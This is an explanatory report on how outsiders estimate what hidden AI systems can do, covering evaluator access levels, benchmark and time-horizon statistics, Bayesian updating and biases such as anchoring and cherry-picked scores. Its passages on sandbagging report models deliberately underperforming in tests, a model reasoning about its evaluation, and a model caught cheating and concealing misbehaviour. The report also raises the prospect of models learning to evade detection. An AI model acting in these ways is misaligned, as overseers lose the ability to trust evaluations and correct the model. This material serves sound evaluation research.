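# Estimating what an AI system can do from outside evidence, and the risk of anchoring on early estimates

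## What can and cannot be seen of an AI system from outside

Estimating an AI system from outside means judging what it can do without being free to inspect or test it. Forecasters need such estimates of today's best systems before they can project what next year's will do. Developers invite independent evaluators to check a model for dangerous abilities, but usually give them limited access for a short time. Governments write rules for systems that only the developer has examined, and they also have to judge the programmes of rival states, which may offer no access at all. Developers, too, decide how fast to move partly by guessing what their competitors have.

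A *hidden system* is an AI system that the analyst cannot inspect or test freely. *Outside evidence* is anything the analyst can observe without the developer's cooperation, plus whatever the developer chooses to publish. A *reading* is a single measured or inferred value for one of the system's abilities, with its error.

The most common reason an AI system stays hidden from outsiders is that its developer does not release its weights. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it and study its inner workings. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the GPT and Claude models, keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access through an interface where customers send text and receive text back.

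Other models never reach customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that people inside and outside the companies are arguing over whether to reserve future frontier models (the most capable of their time) for internal use. Unnamed sources are weak evidence for the size of the gap, and "far more powerful" can't be converted into a number. There is better evidence that unreleased models exist, since The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three at Anthropic whose training runs finished between July and October 2026.

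Developers give some outside evaluators access to a model before its release, but seldom for long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

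Developers choose what to publish, and they can have respectable reasons for leaving things out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended heavy redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check the work.

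### Capability and performance

*Capability* here means what a system can do with the best available prompting, tools and budget. A test measures performance, which is what the system did on one occasion with one set-up. *Elicitation* is evaluators' term for getting a model to show its full capability in a test. When they do it badly, the score can be very wrong.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe how a model's score changed greatly with its scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. One part of a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 measured how well models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. When a project called Naptime gave the same model new scaffolding, it exploited 71%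 at the first attempt and 100% when it had several. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that later systems, with more training in working independently, might depend less on scaffolding, though they called that prediction very uncertain.

A success in a test sets a lower bound on what an AI system can do, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because further training, better scaffolding or a new way of using the model might have turned it into a success. The lower bound also applies only to the kind of task tested. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test, an evaluator can expect it to answer roughly 60% of further questions from the same set, but it may do better or worse on real attacks, which do not come from that set.

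Poor elicitation is only one explanation of a low score. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises testers to check whether the model refused certain questions or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). An outsider who sees only the final score usually cannot distinguish these causes from a real lack of ability.

How strictly to take "no upper bound" is debatable. Developers routinely reason from low scores. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, they check whether a new model scores consistently below an older one that they already judged safe. If it does, they infer that the new model poses no greater risk. Charnock and colleagues hold that evaluators who can retrain a model on their own data get a more reliable upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart would reply that no principled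 method exists for telling when elicitation is complete, and they seem to be right that inability therefore can't be proved. But a failure after weeks of retraining by skilled testers is much better evidence of inability than a failure on a plain prompt, and most practical decisions rest on evidence of that sort.

### Levels of access

The strength of the evidence from a failed test therefore depends on how much access the tester had. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model itself, information about it, and time.

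Evaluators' access to a model ranges from none to full. Without access before release, they have to wait for the commercial product, where safety guardrails can hide the full extent of the model's abilities and query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. *Black-box access* lets them query the model before release and read its outputs, sometimes along with its written reasoning. It can include a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. *Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the internals and lets evaluators retrain the model on custom data. It can also provide log-probabilities, which express how likely the model considers each possible next piece of text. Evaluators can use these to estimate how often the model would give a certain answer without sampling it hundreds of times. *White-box access* lets evaluators inspect all the internal states and change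 the objective on which they retrain the model.

Charnock and colleagues combine these with grades of information into three access levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of topics that the developer left out of the training data.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, including a detailed description of the developer's own test methods.
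- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, up to full internal test reports and transcripts.

They match the levels to three standards in the EU code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods). This is their own reading of the text, which they admit is open to interpretation. AL1, the lowest level, already includes the 20 business days, so the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time to meet it. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

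The argument for deeper access is that it reduces two kinds of error. Evaluators can miss a dangerous capability (a *false negative*) or overestimate the model's dangerous capabilities (a *false positive*). Short black-box tests make false negatives more likely because evaluators have no time to build tools for the particular model or fix a broken test. More time also reduces false positives because evaluators can repeat a surprising result and learn more about how it came about.

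Companies have reasons to refuse evaluators deeper access. It takes up staff time and can leak secrets. For example, an evaluator who sees log-probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Companies are also cautious about sharing information, even when they grant unusually deep access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

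Most forecasters, rival developers and foreign governments are below AL1. They have the commercial product, if there is one, and whatever other evidence they can collect.

### Four kinds of outside evidence

Outside analysts can collect four kinds of evidence about an AI system. For each kind, they rely on a chain of assumptions to infer what they want to know from what they see.

| Kind of evidence | What the analyst observes | What the analyst infers | What the analyst must assume |
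|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The share of test tasks that a model completed, as the developer or an evaluator published it | Ability on similar real tasks, or a latent capability score (one number per model, inferred from many benchmarks) | The tasks resemble real work; elicitation was good; the model neither refused nor sandbagged; the answers were not in its training data |
| Interface signals | Speed, price and any log-probabilities that the public interface returns | The parameter count and parts of the design | The link between these signals and size is known; the developer has not disguised them; size is a guide to capability |
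| Physical and financial signs | Data centres, power supply, chip purchases, spending | Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model | How much of the hardware served one training run, for how long and how efficiently; how compute turns into capability |
| Traces of use | Security incidents, published proofs or code, users' reports | That some system can do at least this | Which model did it; how much people contributed; how many failed attempts stayed out of sight |

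Benchmark scores and traces of use show what a system has done. Interface signals and physical signs show what went into it, so ability still has to be inferred from size or compute. But these signals and signs are harder to hide. A company can withhold a model's scores for months, but it cannot easily conceal a large building and its power supply.

A 2026 forecast shows how much an estimate can depend on its assumptions. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, estimated the *time horizon* of Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The article took the observed jump in the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a latent capability score from the research group Epoch AI, and converted it into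 about 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from roughly 12 hours for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, that gives 12 × 2^2.86, or 87 hours. This estimate depends on the uncertain 12-hour starting point and on the assumption that the relation between index points and doublings still holds in a range where nobody had yet measured it. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR's direct test of an early version of the model gave at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 87-hour estimate is well above that interval, though METR's test was itself at the limit of what it could measure.

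Traces of use raise a different problem, which is that a single result may not show what a model can usually do. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, which a mathematician at Anthropic presented with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Other mathematicians can check such a proof line by line, but they can't tell from it how much of the work the mathematician did, how many attempts came before, or what the computation cost. An analyst would need to know all this to predict how the same model will do on the next problem. Mills also attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. The public saw that evidence only because something had gone wrong, so it isn't a representative sample of what the models can do.

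### Weighing the evidence

None of these signs settles a question alone, so the analyst needs a rule for how far each should move an estimate. Bayes' rule supplies one, and its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that a hidden system can break into well-defended computer networks. Then a report of such a break-in appears, with signs that point to the system. The forecaster thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the system has the capability and a 15% chance if it does not. The second chance is above zero because people misattribute attacks. The likelihood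 ratio is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the original odds of 1/4 by 4 gives even odds, a probability of 50%.

If no report had appeared, the same figures would have given a ratio of 40/85 and lowered the odds to 1 to 8.5, a probability of about 11%. The 40% is the false negative rate and the 15% is the false positive rate. Better access lowers both, so either result, positive or negative, moves the estimate further. For an outsider with a poor view, the ratios stay close to 1 and the evidence changes the estimate little.

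People do not always follow the rule. One common departure from it is *anchoring*, which psychologists have studied in experiments for decades. An *anchor* is a first number or label that pulls later estimates towards itself, and anchoring means staying closer to it than the evidence warrants.

An early estimate based on thin evidence is the one most likely to need revision, because a few more observations can shift it a long way. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used on Claude Mythos Preview, only five would take a person 16 hours or longer, so a handful of successes or failures largely decided the upper part of the estimate. Some months earlier, METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the upper limit of that estimate was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably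 noise from limited data. Early tests also tend to come before anyone has learned to use the model well, as with GPT-4 Turbo and its 5%, which tends to make the estimates too low. The first figure is also the one that news reports carry and people remember, often without its interval, so an analyst who comes to the question later has usually seen the number before learning how little evidence supported it.

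## From benchmark scores to a capability estimate

When a company announces an AI model, outsiders often know little about what it can do beyond the few benchmark scores in the announcement. Each score covers one kind of task, and two companies seldom report the same set. An analyst has to put all these scores on one scale to compare the new model with others, or to guess how it would do on a test it hasn't been given.

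Schools have a similar problem comparing students who sat different exams. The standard solution is item response theory, which estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this to AI models and benchmarks.

### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each AI model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. They combined them as follows:

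expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The logistic function traces an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that the curve is steep when all the questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the curve is shallow.

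The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown beforehand, so the fit has to estimate them together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, 255 unknowns in all. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted them jointly to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This works because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C have scores on another, the fit can compare A with C through B. Ho and colleagues left out models with three scores or fewer because they give too little overlap.

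Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index rescales these estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

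Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which, according to its *Methodology*, produces a range of plausible values for every unknown and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Each model's published interval covers the middle 90% of its range, but only describes its position relative to the two reference models, which have no interval. Because Epoch AI refits everything when new scores arrive, a model's index can shift even if its own scores haven't changed.

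### A worked example

An analyst who wants to place one new model doesn't have to repeat the whole fit. Given a benchmark's difficulty and slope, the formula can be turned round:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose the developer of a hidden system publishes a score of 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and slope 1. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1.0, the score implies a capability of 1.0. The analyst can now predict the system's score on a harder test it hasn't taken. On a benchmark of difficulty 2 and slope 1.5, the expected score is logistic(1.5 × (1 − 2)), or 18%.

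Then the developer publishes a score of 40% on the harder benchmark, which implies a capability of 2 + ln(0.4/0.6)/1.5, or 1.73. The two estimates differ by 0.73 units. Ho and colleagues found that the best models of their day were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap is more than a year of progress.

A least-squares fit to both scores, with the benchmark numbers held fixed, gives a capability of about 1.6. This is closer to the second reading because the second score is nearer the middle of a steeper curve, where a small change in capability makes a larger difference to the score. But a model at 1.6 should have scored 83% and 35%, so the estimate matches neither result. The analyst can't tell from two scores whether the system is better at the second kind of task than its general level suggests, or whether one of the scores is off because of chance, weak elicitation or leaked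 answers.

### Why scores near 0% or 100% say little

On a benchmark of slope 1, the same two-point gain in score means very different things at different levels.

| Scores compared | Difference in implied capability |
|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 0.08 |
| 80% and 82% | 0.13 |
| 90% and 92% | 0.25 |
| 97% and 99% | 1.12 |

Models that score 97% and 99% may therefore be far apart or nearly equal in capability, and chance can easily account for the gap. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is 5 points, which corresponds to 0.2 units of capability. Near 98%, the standard error is only 1.4 points, but that corresponds to 0.7 units. The same happens at the bottom of the scale, where 1% and 3% are as far apart in capability as 97% and 99%.

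A benchmark's useful range depends on its slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the public scale. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better near its own difficulty, but stops separating them sooner on either side.

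To limit the distortion from extreme scores, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. It also corrects scores for guessing and faulty questions, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Guessing on four-option questions gives a score of 25%, which the correction lowers to 0%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers. Without a correction, a model that solved every valid problem would have scored only 57% on those tiers.

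Capability estimates for the strongest models are harder to correct. These models score close to 100% on older benchmarks, so only the newest and hardest benchmarks can separate them. But few models have done well on those, and Ho and colleagues suspected that their method therefore overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks. If so, a strong result on a new benchmark will make a model's estimated capability too high until more models have taken the test and the estimate of its difficulty improves.

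### Time horizons as the same kind of curve

A time horizon also comes from a logistic curve. The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the AI models that took it, whereas METR measures each task's difficulty separately, by how long skilled people need to complete it.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. The tasks in METR's current suite come broadly from software engineering. Human engineers attempt each one, typically about four times, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get valid times this way and used an expert's figure. Each AI then attempts the tasks repeatedly on its own, and METR fits this curve to its results:

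ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(human time)

Here p is the probability of success, and a and b are two numbers fitted for each AI. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%, regardless of how long the AI takes.

Two points determine the whole curve. On METR's original suite, in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Between those success rates, ln(p / (1 − p)) changes by 1.39, and ln(289/27) is 2.37, so the slope is 1.39/2.37, or about 0.58 per natural-log unit of time. If the curve held for longer tasks, the model would complete about 43% of attempts at 8-hour tasks and 28% at 24-hour tasks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which imply a steeper slope of about 1.0. An analyst who knew only Opus 4.5's 50% horizon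 and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope would have estimated Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 73 minutes instead of 27.

Some of this difference in slope may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's curves with a version that gives all AIs the same slope. The shared-slope version predicted results on held-out tasks better on 11 of 12 measures.

#### The October 2026 re-analysis

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data for 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, that could only rise. In a second version, they also let each task's difficulty differ from what its human time suggested.

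The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is therefore barely harder for these AIs than one that takes a few minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

To check that the new curves weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian left out one fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Both new versions predicted better than the shared-slope version on all 12 measures, though the differences for individual AIs were mostly too small to be certain. The estimates changed most for six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the three methods gave nearly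 the same estimates, so the correction matters more for the history of AI progress than for judging a current model.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a general ability for each AI, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. So METR's numbers seem to rank AIs well even where they aren't accurate as task lengths.

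Extrapolating beyond METR's longest tasks, which take a person about 30 hours, is risky because nobody knows whether difficulty continues to rise at the same rate. The estimate of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview depends on the assumption that it does. If difficulty levels off beyond 30 hours, such a horizon would be much less impressive than it sounds, but if it rises more steeply, measured horizons could stay low for years.

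#### What a 50% success rate means

At its 50% horizon, an AI reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails others, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. If success depended only on a task's length and every run were independent, about 60% of the sets would have been. An analyst who wants to predict whether an AI can do a particular job would learn more from the job's content than from its length.

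The variation between tasks also makes it hard to say how the chance of failure changes during a task. Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. If so, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Opus 4.5's was less than a tenth. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on.

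Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve can't support this conclusion. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant chance of failure, can produce exactly the same curve, and so can tasks on which failure becomes more likely towards the end. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. On METR's original suite, they gave some evidence against a falling chance of failure for five frontier models, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. On the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

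Variation between tasks affects the 80% horizon even more than the 50% one. Zhao cites a 2026 analysis by Jonas Moss in which 80% horizons differed by about a factor of ten, depending on whether the curve described a task of typical difficulty or the average over all tasks of that length.

### One capability or several

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks). Epoch AI now includes METR's horizons among the 59 benchmarks in the index, so later agreement between the index and the horizons is weaker evidence that either is right. The original result still suggests that very different tests measure something in common.

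Latent factor models let an analyst test whether one number can summarize an AI system's benchmark scores. They treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus an error specific to that benchmark. If the first factor accounts for most of the variation the benchmarks share, summarizing each system with one number loses little information.

A model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot and found that the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance across the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Both papers took their scores from the same website, Artificial Analysis,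 so they don't confirm each other as strongly as two separate datasets would.

A dominant factor could also reflect models' release dates and sizes rather than general ability. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so all scores rise together even if the underlying skills are separate. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicted, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, although with so few models the fall could be due to chance.

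*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines how model size bears on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis on the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. It gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance, which tracked parameter count. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences hidden abilities and those abilities determine the scores, with some error. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving two large factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variance and a third with 14%.

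Kearns concludes that the dominant factor had largely been a stand-in for size. His own comparisons allow another explanation, however. A version that left out size but used the same S-shaped curve between ability and score split the variance almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have done more than the size term to break up the dominant factor. The curve may not have this effect on other data, since a similar transformation of Zhu's scores raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

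#### Predicting new tests without knowing a model's size

Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its parameter count, training data or training compute. Outsiders rarely know these for a closed model. *Observational scaling laws*, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use benchmark scores instead. As Kearns describes, Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 models on seven benchmarks and condensed them into three numbers per model, which retained 96.7% of the variation. Using only the weaker models, they fitted a curve that predicts the score on a more complex task from these numbers, then extended it to the stronger models. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or parameter count.

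Kearns made a similar comparison, holding out one of his 19 tasks at a time, fitting each method to the lowest 80% of the scores on it and predicting the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 3.56 for predictions from size alone, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 1.16 for his own method. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. Both ways of condensing a model's other scores gave much better predictions than its size did, which is the useful result for an outsider.

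#### The case for several skills

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) reject the single factor. They analysed 285 open models from 170 families. Models in the same family share a design and a training recipe. In their framework, each family has its own starting level in every skill, and more parameters and training data raise the skills by different amounts.

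Cai and colleagues chose the number of skills using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a closer fit and penalises every extra parameter. The criterion improved sharply from one skill to three and levelled off after four. The four skills correspond to mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning, though these names depend partly on the one benchmark they picked to define each skill. The skills also overlap, since the family levels for logical reasoning correlated above 0.5 with those for both mathematics and common sense.

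The number of factors depends heavily on the rule for counting them. Zhu found only one using a stricter rule, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would produce. But Zhu also tested prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of economically useful work, a single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but unlikely to be chance, at least with the linear methods, which predicted best. The single average did better than three factors with methods based on decision trees.

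A single number is good enough for most comparisons between models, especially models released years apart. It is less reliable for judging one particular skill or choosing between models released in the same season. Zhu's single average was still off by almost half the standard deviation of the models' scores. Ho and colleagues found that some of these errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than expected from their general capability on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An analyst judging an unreleased Claude model could therefore start from its general score and raise the coding estimate by the amount that earlier Claude models exceeded theirs. The analyst could not make this correction for a developer's first model, or for a skill that the developer's earlier models were never tested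 on.

### When developers choose which scores to publish

All these methods treat the available scores as a fair sample of what a model can do, but the scores in a launch announcement may not be one. If a developer runs many benchmarks and publishes the most flattering results, the estimate will be too high even if every published score is correct.

Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, and each gives an estimate of the model's capability with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.3 units. The developer publishes only the four highest estimates. If the errors are normally distributed, those four are on average about 0.9 standard deviations, or 0.27 units, too high. That is about six months of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured. The four estimates will also tend to agree with one another more closely than four chosen at random, which makes the capability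 estimate look more certain than it is.

Kearns cites Singh and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that selective reporting had skewed the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. The Open LLM Leaderboard tried to discourage the practice by making every submitted model's results public and permanent.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. Epoch AI guards against this mainly by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they are favorable to the model. Of the 59 benchmarks in the index, only 14 rely on scores from developers, and most of those are old tests that matter little for current models. A milder upward bias may remain, because Epoch AI takes a model's highest score when it has results from several settings. This fits the aim of measuring capability under the best conditions,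 but a model with more attempts has more chances of a lucky result.

These protections don't exist for an unreleased model, and the developer's own scores may be the only ones available. Statistical methods alone can't solve this problem. Cai and colleagues, for instance, assume that after accounting for a model's abilities, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on how high it would have been, which is false if the developer hides bad results.

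The analyst can still learn from missing scores. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a new model beats its predecessor on a well-known coding benchmark, and that there is a 90% chance the developer would publish the score if it did and a 30% chance if it didn't. If the announcement leaves the benchmark out, the likelihood ratio is 10/70, and the odds fall to 4 to 7, a probability of about 36%. The result depends on how consistently the developer has published that benchmark before. Developers also drop tests for innocent reasons, such as every recent model scoring close to 100%, and in that case the analyst learns almost nothing from the omission.

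## Why a test score can miss what a system can do

Even if a developer publishes every score, some may be poor estimates of what its model can do. A model can fail a task it would have completed with better tools, or pass one without the skill the testers meant to measure.

Evaluators treat a pass as far stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a hidden system can or can't do some hard task. A system that can do it has a 60% chance of passing an ordinary test, while one that can't has a 2% chance of passing through luck or a scoring error. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the system can do the task from 50% to 97%, but a failure lowers it only to 29%. The table repeats the calculation for two other kinds of test, again with invented figures.

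| Kind of test | Chance of a pass if the system has the capability | Chance of a pass if it lacks it | Probability of the capability after a pass | Probability of the capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 60% | 2% | 97% | 29% |
| Test with skilled testers, good tools and a large budget | 90% | 2% | 98% | 9% |
| Ordinary test that a system can pass by cheating | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

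Better methods of drawing out what a system can do make a failure much stronger evidence that the system lacks the ability, but they hardly change how much a pass shows. Cheating mainly weakens the evidence from a pass, so a pass sets a lower bound on capability only if it was genuine.

A genuine pass shows that a model can do a task, though perhaps not every time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Because this report's definition of capability allows a generous budget, 14 is the better measure of it, as long as somebody can tell the good attempts from the bad ones. Four is the more useful figure for a user who needs the job done right the first time.

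The same essay mentions agents (models that work through a task on their own) that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the tasks were unusually well specified, but nobody would have predicted the agents' success from a naive reading of their time horizons.

METR fits a time horizon to a model's passes and failures together, so the estimate can be too high as well as too low. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that the suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

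### Why a reading can be too low

Weak prompting or poor tools can hide most of a capability, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% showed. More recent evidence about tools is less direct. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, but found no comparable speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on that set-up. If so, an analyst who followed only WeirdML V2 would have underestimated how fast models were improving at work with tools. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so it may have too little data to reveal a change of pace. Comparing benchmarks also doesn't show how much any one model would gain from tools.

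A small budget can also lower a score, because a model with more money for computation can try more ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a recent experiment in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for every 1% gain in speed, though it called this figure very uncertain. At that rate, $10,000 of human effort would buy about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

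METR calls the budget at which AI and human work are equally good value the *expenditure horizon*. Its estimates for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. This fits a pattern METR had seen before, in which agents do cheap, simple tasks faster than people but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. On work like this, spending much more on a model that has failed may improve its result only a little. But the speedrun is a severe test, because the models started from code that people had already optimized heavily. Extra attempts may help far more on an ordinary benchmark task, as they probably would on the ten long tasks that Opus 4.6 solved only sometimes.

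A model can also score low because it refuses questions it could have answered. If it refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 80% of the other 70 right, its score is 56%. Leaving out the refused questions gives 80%, but that is too high if those questions were harder than the rest. Evaluators can avoid the problem if the developer gives them a version that refuses less. METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, for its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders with only the commercial product have to guess how many failures were refusals.

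Some models also recognize that they are being tested and may perform differently than in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and reasoned about the evaluation environment. The possibility that a model is holding back weakens the evidence from a failure, though METR's observation doesn't show that Sol did so. Suppose a capable model would deliberately underperform in one test out of three. Its chance of passing with skilled testers then falls from 90% to 60%, and a failure leaves the probability of the capability at 29%, the same as after an ordinary test without the extra work on tools and prompts.

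Similarly, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models showed far fewer such faults, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection.

### Why a reading can be too high

A model's training data may include test questions and their answers, which evaluators call *contamination*. Suppose a model would get 50% on new questions, but a fifth of the benchmark has leaked and the model has memorized all those answers. It will then score 60%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that adds 0.41 units to its estimated capability, or about nine months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured.

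Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. An outsider can look for a model that does much better on an old public benchmark than its other scores would predict. This is only a warning sign, because a real strength would produce the same pattern. Claude models' better-than-expected results on SWE-bench Verified, for example, could come from skill at coding, from leaked answers or from both.

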